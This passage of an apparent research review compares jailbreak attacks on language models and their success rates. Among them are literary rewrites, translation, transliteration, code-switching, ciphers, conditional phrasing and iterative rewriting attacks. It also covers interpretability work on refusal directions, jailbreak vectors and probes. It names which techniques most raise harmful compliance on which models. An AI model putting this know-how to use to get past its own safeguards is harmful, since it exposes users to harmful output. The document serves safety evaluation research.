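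Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from how often it returned nothing. It gave a non-empty response to 56.1% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a response, TAP succeeded 10.13% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.74% on Fable 5 and 12.07% on Fable 5.1. PAP succeeded 3.07%, 0.69% and 9.50% of the time, respectively. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion. However, an empty response may be the result of a safeguard, so the unadjusted rates better measure how exposed a user of the deployed model would be.

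Franco attacked Fable 5.1 later than Fable 5 and with a newer attacking model, which makes the two results hard to compare. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success under TAP and PAP by similar amounts. But TAP can recover from a poor first attempt, while PAP depends on a single rewrite, so a stronger attacker might help PAP more. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco has not done so.

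The models' safety ranking also depends on how many judges must agree and which harms the requests cover. If one judge's vote counted as a success, Opus 4.8 would be the least safe model, at 10.39% against 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If all five had to agree, Fable 5.1 would be the least safe, by 4.11% to 1.37%. Under TAP alone, Opus 4.8 did much worse than the others on cybersecurity requests (11.4%, against 0.6% for Fable 5 and 1.1% for Fable 5.1). Fable 5.1 did worst on ethical and social subjects such as hate speech, at 13.9% against about 8% for each of the others. Two studies could therefore rank the same models differently under the same attack just because they asked about different harms.

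### Requests rewritten as literature

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, tested 31 models with harmful requests that another model had rewritten in five literary or scholarly styles. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones 55.14% (the abstract gives 55.75% overall). Success rates by style ranged from 36.83% for one based on stream of consciousness to 64.68% for one based on theological debate.

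Besides rewording the request, each style gives the model a task, such as interpreting a text or resolving a debate, and the harmful content is supposed to emerge from the task. The benchmark therefore combines an unfamiliar style with a competing objective. A version that changed the style but simply asked for the same thing would measure the effect of wording alone.

The judge models may have inflated the result. Galisai and colleagues told them to mark a response as unsafe when unsure, and showed them the response but not the request. Long literary analyses are probably unclear more often than plain refusals, so this rule could have raised the unsafe rate for rewritten requests much more than the baseline. The three judge models were also among the 31 models tested.

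Success rates on rewritten requests varied widely between models, from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's models averaged about 3% on the original requests and 16.7% on the rewritten ones, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 went from about 2% to 74.1%. A tester who saw only the results on the original requests would have had no reason to expect such a difference.

Gemma 4 31B was tested in both this benchmark and the MLCommons one, and both draw their requests from the same MLCommons collection. In the MLCommons benchmark, it gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests, but in this one, 68.4% of its responses were unsafe under the literary styles. The benchmarks use different judges, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But if Gemma did well in the MLCommons benchmark by recognizing attack formats, that ability apparently did not extend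 to literary ones.

Galisai and colleagues break down each model's results by kind of harm but not by style, so their results can't show whether the models rank in the same order under all five styles.

### Plain translation and cross-lingual attacks

Plain translation now rarely works on some models. In nine of the languages tested in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), including Amharic, Basque and Bengali, translated requests succeeded at most 0.6% of the time on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and at most 2.4% on OpenAI's gpt-oss. The rates on Olmo-32B ranged from 7.8% to 25.8%, so some developers have evidently defended against translated requests much better than others.

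In *RedDarwin* (2026), by contrast, cross-lingual attacks succeeded against GPT-OSS 86.0% of the time, more often than any of the other nine attack categories. The two studies used different requests and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 80 points. The cross-lingual attacks probably did more than translate the requests, and the system behind *RedDarwin* also revised its attacks to make them more effective. Scores labelled "translation", like those labelled "paraphrase", may therefore need to be separated by whether the attacks changed only the form of a request or also added something to it.

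Translation quality also matters. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that just translating a harmful request no longer worked well on models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, but spreading the request over several turns of conversation still did. In Xhosa and Zulu, replacing machine translation with human translation raised the success rate of these conversations by 28.6% and 30.6%. Some of the models' apparent safety in those languages therefore came from poor translations that they could not follow.

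Models can also handle jailbreaks poorly in languages with plenty of training text. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that, for at least one of the two models it tested, only about half of the responses to jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of request.

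*Minionese* (2026) tested several ways of changing a request's language on three models. Ordinary translation attacks succeeded more often in languages with less training text. When requests mixed languages, success depended much less on which languages were used. When a language was written in another script, success depended mainly on the script. A benchmark that groups all these methods as "translation" could have a high or low average success rate depending on which ones it includes.

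### Whether models keep their order

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on plain requests and under 30 attacks. Grok 4.1 Fast was the least safe on the plain SORRY-Bench requests, with 60.68% safe responses against at least 87.95% for the others. Under attack it was the second safest, at 46.39%, behind GPT-5.2 at 54.26%. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is about −0.05, but a comparison of only five models could miss even a strong relationship.

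The attack results came from different requests, and the judge's labels are hard to interpret. The judge classed 80.76% of GPT-5.2's responses under attack as refusals but only 54.26% as safe, so it must have labelled at least a quarter as both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues explain that a response can begin with a refusal and then give harmful content. Franco saw the same pattern in about a fifth of the confirmed successes read by hand, so at least some of these double labels are probably correct.

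Ma and colleagues also found that, under one attack, 97% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses were safe in English but 3% were safe in Chinese. Testing that attack only in English could have missed the problem, and testing plain Chinese requests could have missed it too, since Chinese is not a low-resource language. Their separate multilingual score doesn't test for this problem because it measures how well models classify harmful text in 18 languages, not whether they comply with requests.

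*RedDarwin* reports results by attack family for four models, each tested on the same 50 requests. Role-play was the most effective family on a Qwen model (79.0%) and a DeepSeek model (81.0%), cross-lingual attacks were the most effective on GPT-OSS, and manipulation of the model's reasoning was the most effective on GPT-5.6 Luna (36.4%). Luna was therefore safer overall, but the families did not rank in the same order on all four models.

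Revising the attacks can change the order of families even within one model. On DeepSeek, the original role-play attacks succeeded 41.3% of the time and attacks disguised as programming tasks 74.0%. After revision, role-play rose to 81.0% and the programming attacks fell to 67.0%. A family's average success rate depends on how much work has gone into its attacks as well as on the model's weaknesses.

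*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, provides evidence of a general difference between models. It tested attacks built from 67 techniques, including role-play, encoding and translation. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological or cyber threats. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An expert's 500 combinations gave the same order, with 385 universal against Grok, 231 against Gemini and none against the other two.

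The researchers withheld the names of the techniques, so outsiders can't tell whether encoding and translation would each produce this order. Some techniques raised success on both Grok and Gemini in every area, while others helped only in certain cases. The study also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. In Franco's study, adaptive attacks sometimes broke Fable 5, so finding no universal attack doesn't mean the model is secure.

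A safeguard outside the model could also make it do well under every transform. Timm and colleagues tested the models through their developers' public interfaces, which can include separate filters. A filter that reads the answers could block harmful ones whether the request came in base64, Swahili or plain English. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI had strengthened the filters around GPT-5.6. Those tests used different attacks from FAR.AI's, but the filters may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal attack on Sol. If so, Sol's good result would be due more to the filters than to any general tendency of the model to refuse.

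## Whether variants within a family agree and break the same requests

Comparing models mixes many differences at once, including their age, their developers and any filters around them. A tester can avoid this by keeping one model and one set of requests and changing only the transform. In this example, two transforms each break three of six requests:

| Request | Transform X | Transform Y |
|---|---|---|
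| 1 | Complies | Refuses |
| 2 | Complies | Refuses |
| 3 | Complies | Refuses |
| 4 | Refuses | Complies |
| 5 | Refuses | Complies |
| 6 | Refuses | Complies |

Both success rates are 50%. But a developer who fixed every request that X breaks would leave Y as effective as before.

### Measuring overlap

Every request falls into one of four cells:

| | Y breaks it | Y does not |
|---|---|---|
| X breaks it | a | b |
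| X does not | c | d |

The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between the two transforms when a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0:

phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The *Jaccard index* is the share of requests broken by either transform that both of them broke:

Jaccard = a / (a + b + c)

Suppose there are 100 requests and each transform breaks 30. If both transforms break nine of the same requests, then a = 9, b = 21, c = 21 and d = 49. Both ad and bc are 441, so phi is zero. This is the correct result for unrelated transforms, which would be expected to share 30% of 30 requests, or nine. The table also shows the two extremes.

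| Requests both break | Phi | Jaccard | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 9 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0 | −0.43 | 0.00 | 60% |

The Jaccard index and phi both depend on the transforms' success rates. Two unrelated transforms that each break 90% of requests have a Jaccard index of 0.82, because both succeed on most requests. If one transform breaks 30 of 100 requests and another breaks ten of those 30, phi is only 0.51, even though the second transform breaks no additional requests.

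Requests that the model answers even in their plain form can make unrelated transforms look alike. Suppose the model complies with 20 of 100 requests in their plain form and under both transforms, and each transform independently breaks ten of the other 80. The phi coefficient between the two transforms is then about 0.58, entirely because of the 20 requests that needed no transform, so it's better to leave those out.

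Chance, by contrast, lowers the measured agreement. If every request has a 30% chance of breaking on each run, two runs of the same transform will both break only about 9% of requests, and phi will be near zero. Zhang and colleagues simulated outcomes driven by a single factor and found that the first principal component explained 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, but 73% with ten. So a tester should run each transform at least twice and check how well its own runs agree before concluding that two transforms disagree.

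### Translating one part of a request

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) published rare paired results in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They split each of 190 harmful requests into the words that ask for something and the words that describe the harmful act. In a harmless request such as "Write a guide to baking bread", the first part would be "Write a guide" and the second "baking bread". They translated one part or the other into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English.

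Mistral Small 4 refused about equally often whether the asking words or the harmful words were in Chinese, and the two refusal rates differed by only 2.6 percentage points. But 31 of the 190 requests changed outcome. The model refused 18 only when the asking words were in Chinese, and 13 only when the harmful words were. In Spanish, 30 requests changed outcome, but 28 of them changed in the same direction, so the rates differed by 13.7 points.

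Mistral's published refusal rates ranged from 73.7% to 88.4% across the versions tested, leaving 22 to 50 requests per version that it did not refuse. Given these rates and the 31 changes, the Jaccard index for the two Chinese versions must be between about 0.23 and 0.51. Of the 22 to 24 requests that Mistral did not refuse with the asking words in Spanish, it refused only two when the harmful words were in Spanish instead.

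DeepSeek's refusals changed on only five requests between the two Chinese versions, so the versions were nearly interchangeable for that model. Zhou and colleagues drew one response per prompt, so chance may account for some of Mistral's 31 changes. They also measured refusals here, not harmful answers.

### Variants of one attack

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, studied what researchers miss when they report only the best version of an attack. They proposed two measures. Variant sensitivity compares the best version with the average one:

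variant sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

It is zero if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one works. The other is union coverage, written here with S₁ to Sₖ for the sets of requests that the variants break and P for the set of all requests tried:

union coverage = |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ| / |P|

where the bars mean the number of requests in a set.

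Their first test used PAIR, the attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. They gave the rewriting model three instructions (use role-play, appeal to logic or appeal to authority) and applied each to the same 100 requests. The last column below shows the union coverage that the three success rates would produce if the variants were independent, and is not from their paper.

| Model and rounds of rewriting | Role-play | Logic | Authority | Union coverage | If independent |
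|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, one round | 19% | 17% | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B, three rounds | 53% | 55% | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one round | 28% | 31% | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three rounds | 61% | 64% | 75% | 93% | 96% |

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that the variants complement each other because they break different requests, but luck could produce the same result. After one round, the share of requests broken by at least one variant is almost what unrelated variants would give, which fits their conclusion. But if every request had the same 24% chance of breaking under the appeal to authority, three independent runs of that variant would break 1 − 0.76³, or 56%, which is more than the three different variants broke together. The study has no such repeated runs for comparison. This control matters because Nguyen and colleagues eventually broke half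 of their requests just by resubmitting them unchanged.

The second test used bijection learning, an attack that teaches a model a made-up cipher through examples and then sends the request in that cipher. The 36 variants tested differed in how many of the 26 letters the cipher left unchanged and how many examples preceded the request.

| Model | Best variant | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
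|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Across both attacks, union coverage was 18 to 33 points above the best single variant. The sensitivity figures are less informative because they depend on how many ineffective variants the researchers include. On Qwen and Llama, 24 of the 36 variants never succeeded. Excluding them lowers variant sensitivity to 0.59 for Qwen and 0.52 for Llama.

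A bigger problem with reading these as results about encoding is that the best variant on each model left all 26 letters unchanged, which by the paper's own definition means the request was not encoded. On Mistral, the unencoded variants alone broke 95% of the requests. In Yuan and colleagues' early cipher study, too, the attacks succeeded mostly because of the text around the request.

The comparison between encoded and unencoded requests is still useful, and for two models the published unions are enough to fill in the two-by-two table. On Llama, the only variants that succeeded left either all 26 letters unchanged or 18 of them. The unencoded variants broke 31 requests and the encoded ones broke 16. Together they broke 43 different requests, so they had four in common. Chance would give about five. Phi is −0.06 and the Jaccard index is 0.09. On Qwen, the unencoded variants broke 83 requests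 and the encoded ones broke 12. They had ten in common, as chance predicts, so phi is about zero.

This is probably not all noise. The six Llama variants with 18 unchanged letters would have broken about 30 requests between them if they were independent, but they broke 16, so they tended to break the same ones. The six unencoded variants also overlapped more than chance would predict, breaking 31 requests between them instead of about 49. Each group was therefore fairly consistent, but the two groups broke almost unrelated sets of requests. This is some evidence that encoding even eight letters changes which requests break, though the numbers are tiny and a modest link between the groups could easily have gone unnoticed.

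### Grammatical form

Variants seem most likely to agree in the plain rewording family, since any model can read them. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) put 100 harmful requests into eight grammatical forms, including commands, questions in different tenses and conditional sentences. It tested 16 open models and allowed ten attempts per request.

The conditional form was the most successful on every model, but its advantage over a plain command ranged from 15 percentage points on Tulu-3 70B to 71 on Apertus 8B. With one response per request, Gemma-2 2B complied with 24 of the 100 requests in conditional form, two in declarative form and none as commands. Even if both declarative successes were among the 24 conditional ones, the Jaccard index between the two sets would be only 0.08.

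A score for "paraphrase" therefore depends heavily on which grammatical forms the tester chooses. On SORRY-Bench, turning instructions into questions barely changed the order of the models, so a tester who tried only that form might have concluded that grammar doesn't matter. However, a conditional sentence may do slightly more than reword a request. Asking how someone would bake bread if they wanted to makes the baking hypothetical, so the request becomes slightly more like a story.

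When the surface of a request is changed at random, which version works may be mostly luck. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an attack that tries many such changes until one succeeds, and found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request. If that holds generally, having a hundred tries is enough to explain high union coverage across a hundred misspelled copies, even if each copy did not find a different gap.

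### Four ways of changing the language

*Minionese*, the benchmark that found different patterns for different language attacks, applied four methods to the same 385 harmful requests. It covered 18 languages in four tiers, from those with the most training text (such as English and French) to those with the least (such as Yoruba and Guaraní). It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

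| Method | What it does | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translates the whole request | Low-resource languages: about 8% on Llama in the top tier, over 70% in the bottom two |
| Translationese | Translates the request, translates it back, then translates it again | Better than translation in the middle tiers: 48% against 15% for Hindi on Llama |
| Code-switching | Translates only the words that make the request harmful | Every tier, including 85% for Zulu on Llama and 62% on Aya |
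| Transliteration | Translates the request and writes it in another script | Languages with non-Latin scripts: 99% for Korean on Llama, but 0% for French on Aya and Qwen |

In Korean attacks on Aya, translation succeeded 14% of the time, translationese 51% and transliteration 98%. *Minionese* doesn't report which requests each method broke, but the gap between translation and transliteration limits how much their successes can overlap. At least 84% of the requests must have had different outcomes under those two methods, and the Jaccard index can't be above 14/98, or about 0.14.

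For languages such as Scottish Gaelic, transliteration meant converting the translated prompt to Latin letters. Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so the text should hardly change, yet attack success on Qwen fell from 90% under translation to 0% under transliteration. A processing error seems at least as likely an explanation as a real difference in the model, and such an error would affect the claim that script determines whether transliteration works.

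The judge also counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success. The researchers removed garbled and wrong-language responses, but a fluent answer to a misunderstood question would still count. This matters most for the highest rates, such as 100% for Yoruba on Llama. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which scored refusals and harmful content separately, also found that Llama 3.1 8B refused no Yoruba prompts. So Llama probably did refuse none of them, but the 100% doesn't mean it gave 385 harmful answers. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, which tested newer commercial models, only DeepSeek exceeded a 10% success rate under plain translation, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

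Does translation change *which* requests break, or does it just make all of them somewhat easier or harder? Zhang and colleagues can answer this better than most, because they drew ten responses for each prompt. Their statistical model is

log-odds of a safe response = α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

Here θ is the AI model's general safety and δ is its adjustment for the language. β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the general effect of the language, and τ is the extra effect of that language on that particular request. The multiplier α reflects how sharply a request separates safe models from unsafe ones. If translation affected all requests alike, τ would always be zero and could be dropped from the statistical model.

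Leaving τ out lowered the AUC on held-out responses from 0.940 to 0.888. Estimates of τ from two halves of the data correlated at 0.904, so τ isn't just noise. Even after allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of the requests compared were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, although severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated requests with extreme values and found cultural or conceptual mismatches in 12. A correct Bengali translation can still seem less threatening than the original, or refer to something that makes little sense to Bengali speakers.

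### Korean language and Korean context

Most benchmarks translate a request but leave its American agencies and places unchanged. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varies language and local context separately. For 670 requests with local references, human translators produced all four combinations of English or Korean language and American or Korean context. For example, a harmless question about visiting the Statue of Liberty could become one about a palace in Seoul, in either language. Another 565 requests had no local references, so they needed only an English and a Korean version.

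Lee and colleagues scored each response by how many harmful elements it contained, weighted by severity, and averaged the scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 14 models, switching the language to Korean lowered the score by about ten points on average, and switching the context to Korean lowered it by about four. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the language effect was seven to eight points smaller in a Korean context.

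This result may not mean that Korean users are safer, because the attack prompts used role-play, disguises and emotional appeals. When the researchers asked for the same things directly, the average gap between the languages shrank to 0.9 points, but that average combined opposite results. Five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while five open ones complied 6.0 points *more* often. Under the original attack prompts, the same kind of open models had scored 13.7 points lower in Korean.

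The two tests use different measures, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable, but the change of direction matters. Lee and colleagues suggest that red-teamers had refined the attacks against mostly American models, and that translation spoiled some of the wording that made them work. If so, translating a plain request tests whether refusals carry over to Korean, while translating a finished attack partly tests whether the attack still works in Korean. The models were also more cautious in general in Korean, refusing up to roughly twice as many harmless requests.

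Other models also differ in whether they are safer in English or in other languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found that English was the safest of ten languages for the open models it tested, but one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet.

### Whether translation and encoding are coherent families

On this evidence, translation attacks do not form a coherent family. Models ranked in nearly opposite orders under French and Malayalam, and within a single language the success rate can range from 14% to 98% depending on the method. The same change of language can raise or lower compliance depending on the rest of the prompt. Narrower groups may be more consistent, such as plain translation into low-resource languages, where Malayalam and Tamil produced the same model ranking. Evaluators who report a translation score should at least name the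 languages and the method.

Encoding is harder to judge, since scores on different ciphers can agree just because some models can't read them. Nobody seems to have published results on the separate question of whether base64 and a Caesar cipher break the same requests in a model that can read both. The bijection results suggest that small changes to a cipher may matter, but they come from small models that may have struggled to read it.

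Even less data exists on overlap between families. GPT-4o complied with 46% of SORRY-Bench requests when they were encoded in a Caesar cipher and 26% when they were translated into Malayalam. All of the requests that succeeded in Malayalam may also have succeeded in the cipher, or none of them may have, so the share that succeeded in at least one of the two could be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

The public human labels for SORRY-Bench cover only about 1.4% of the possible combinations of model, transform and request, which is too few to narrow that range. A table of individual outcomes from Xie and colleagues' full runs would narrow it. With 440 requests, phi has a standard error of about 0.05 when two transforms are unrelated, so a correlation as small as 0.1 would be detectable.

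## What model internals show about shared and separate causes

Two transforms can succeed on different requests and still work for the same reason inside the model. Success rates can't show that reason, so some researchers study the model's internal computations. This requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

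### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers.

Suppose a model's activations were only two numbers, which averaged (6, 2) over many harmful requests and (2, 2) over many harmless ones. The difference between the averages, (4, 0), is a *direction* in the activations. A new prompt with activations (5, 7) is far along this direction because its first number is high.

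A *linear probe* predicts a property of a prompt from its activations by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding the results. In the example, a probe could label a prompt harmful if its first number is above 4. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

*Steering* adds a direction to the activations, or removes it from them, while the model runs. In the example, removing the direction would turn (5, 7) into (0, 7). If steering changes the model's behaviour, the direction affects that behaviour, which a probe alone can't establish. But any large enough disturbance may also disrupt an attack, so researchers compare the result with that of a random vector of the same length.

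Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests in this way. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that removing the direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Because adding the direction can cause a refusal even when the request is harmless, a steering experiment that stops an attack this way doesn't show why the attack worked.

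### A vector from one attack that stops others

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026). They ran the same requests with and without an attack, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences over 282 requests. This average, the *jailbreak vector*, describes how that attack shifts the model's activations. They then subtracted the vector from the model's activations while it processed other kinds of attack that had previously succeeded. If two attacks work in the same way, undoing the shift from one should also stop the other.

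The table shows how many of the previously successful attacks still worked. For the last column, the researchers first removed each vector's component along a harmfulness direction, which they built by comparing harmful and harmless questions.

| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
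| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | 58% |

(The study also covers two Llama 3 models. Their published figures for the last column are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error, so they are not in the table.)

Jailbreak vectors stopped nearly all of the attacks, even ones as different as personas, poems and nonsense strings found by GCG, while random vectors stopped between a fifth and two fifths. Removing the harmfulness part of the jailbreak vectors reduced their advantage over a random vector by between about half and three quarters in four of the models, but by almost nothing in MPT. So in most of these models, the attacks seem to share a weakened harmfulness signal, along with something else.

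In the first version of the study, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) checked that Vicuna 13B still answered harmless questions after they subtracted a jailbreak vector. The check matters because subtraction might simply push the model toward refusing everything. The harmfulness direction used here does make models refuse harmless questions when added, so it probably mixes recognition of harm with refusal. The result for Qwen is less convincing because steering cut its accuracy on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points, compared with at most 2.8 for the Vicuna models and MPT. Damage to the model may therefore explain some of Qwen's near-perfect score.

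The study's choice of attacks is a larger problem for this question. Both the first and final versions leave out the base64 and ROT13 attacks from Wei and colleagues' collection. Most of the attacks that worked well enough to supply a vector add a role, a style or an instruction to the request, so they don't represent plain rewording either.

Translation appears mainly as a control. Italian versions of the requests succeeded only 3.7% of the time on Vicuna 13B, and the researchers treated the Italian vector as little more than noise. But in their first set of results, an average of 38% of attacks still worked after the researchers subtracted the Italian vector, compared with 79% for a random vector and about 3% for the jailbreak vectors. Translation may therefore shift activations partly in the same way as the attacks do. However, because the Italian translations almost never worked as attacks,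 they are weak evidence of how a successful translation attack works.

On MPT, two of the attacks are closer to encoding and translation. One obfuscates the request, and the other is an English question with an instruction to answer in Italian. Subtracting their vectors left average success rates of 0% and 7%. This hints that the shared mechanism extends to encoding and translation, but the evidence comes from one small model released in 2023, and the request in the second attack is still in English.

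### The refusal direction across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran steering experiments on translation in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages, found the refusal direction in English, and removed it while models processed the other languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in every language where the models had mostly refused. Directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90%.

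In the reverse experiment, adding the English direction reduced Gemma 2 9B's compliance to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

When a model refuses a request in Thai, it seems to rely on much the same internal signal as when it refuses one in English. But the experiments don't directly show why that signal fails to stop the answer when a translation attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models distinguish harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. In their plots, the activations for translated requests that got past refusal lay between the harmful and harmless groups.

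Their numerical measure, the silhouette score, supports this only in part. It runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for harmful and harmless requests was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German, as the explanation predicts. But it was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, even though the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. The researchers attribute the higher Yoruba score to the harmful requests forming a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

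The relationship looks much clearer in Ivanova (2026), *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, which adds three languages and tests Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score | Compliance after adding the English refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | Not given |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | Not given |
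| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Adding the English refusal direction roughly halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, so the refusal mechanism can work in languages where the model hardly ever refuses. Some of that effect may be indiscriminate, since the direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. "Compliance" here means only that a classifier found no refusal, so a confused response to a Tajik request that the model couldn't read would count as compliance.

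Ivanova also took refusal directions from Bashkir and Tajik and concluded that they have little or no effect in any language. The published rates for Tajik don't fully support this. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. Ivanova's own measure divides the rise by the largest rise possible:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

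For Belarusian this gives (0.72 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247), or about 0.63, which is a substantial effect. The Bashkir direction had a much smaller effect, raising English compliance only to 6%. If the model rarely refuses in a language, there may be too few refusals to estimate the direction well. In that case, weak transfer wouldn't mean that refusals in that language work differently.

### Probes that fail on new attacks

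Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence for separate causes in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods, including leetspeak, to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from the prompt's activations whether each attempt would succeed. They report 10,800 attempts, which is 300 more than 35 × 300. The extra 300 may be the requests in their original form.

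When the test data contained the same attack methods as the training data, the probes' accuracy was above 80% on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method was usually below 70% and often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training, where the probes transferred better. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

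But a probe can fail on a new attack even when every attack works for the same reason. Suppose the training data consists of role-play prompts, 90% of which succeed, and misspelled prompts, 10% of which succeed. A probe that detects only role-play, and not the cause of success, will be right 90% of the time, because it predicts success for role-play and failure for everything else. If a new attack without role-play succeeds 90% of the time, the same probe will be right only 10% of the time.

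Scarce data adds to the problem. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack succeeded in only 14% of 300 attempts, or about 42 times, and the other attacks had fewer successes. The probes also read only the end of the prompt, so they would miss a shared signal that appeared after the model began its response. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

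They did use the probes to steer the model, shifting its activations toward or away from compliance. The shifts worked, especially those based on nonlinear probes, so the probes had found something that affects behaviour. But the researchers tested the shifts on 100 plain harmful requests, so the results don't show that one attack depends on a feature that another doesn't use. The case for separate causes still rests on the failed predictions.

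These results are compatible with those of Ball and colleagues, whose jailbreak vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At a cosine of 0.6, only 0.6², or 36%, of one vector's squared length lies along the other. So two attacks can share enough for one vector to stop both, even though most of each shift is particular to its attack. A probe may pick up the part particular to one attack and fail on the next.

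### Recognizing harm and refusing

Part of the disagreement may come from treating refusal and recognition of harm as one thing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They took a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the user's request, and a refusal direction from activations at the tokens just after it, where the model is about to respond.

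Steering models along the harmfulness direction led them to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing their judgement of whether the instruction was harmful. In a summary of the work, the researchers add that a model may refuse an instruction it judges harmless.

This evidence from model internals supports the earlier distinction between recognizing harm (h) and then refusing (r). One attack might weaken the harm signal and another the refusal signal.

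Chua and colleagues looked for such a difference in Llama-3.1-8B and found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured both signals for successful prompts from three attacks. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR has another model rewrite the request repeatedly, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt | Refusal signal at the end of the prompt | Both signals during the response |
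|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| PAIR | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

For DAN and PAIR, the signals during the response resembled those during an ordinary harmful answer, so the model seems to detect the harm once it is writing the answer, but too late to stop. A probe applied only to the prompt would miss this kind of shared signal.

PAIR prompts activated the refusal direction strongly yet succeeded, which is odd if that direction governs refusal. Chua and colleagues also state that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the response starts, which doesn't fit their own PAIR result. They measured the direction at layer 27 of 32, and that late in the model it may reflect something other than the decision to refuse.

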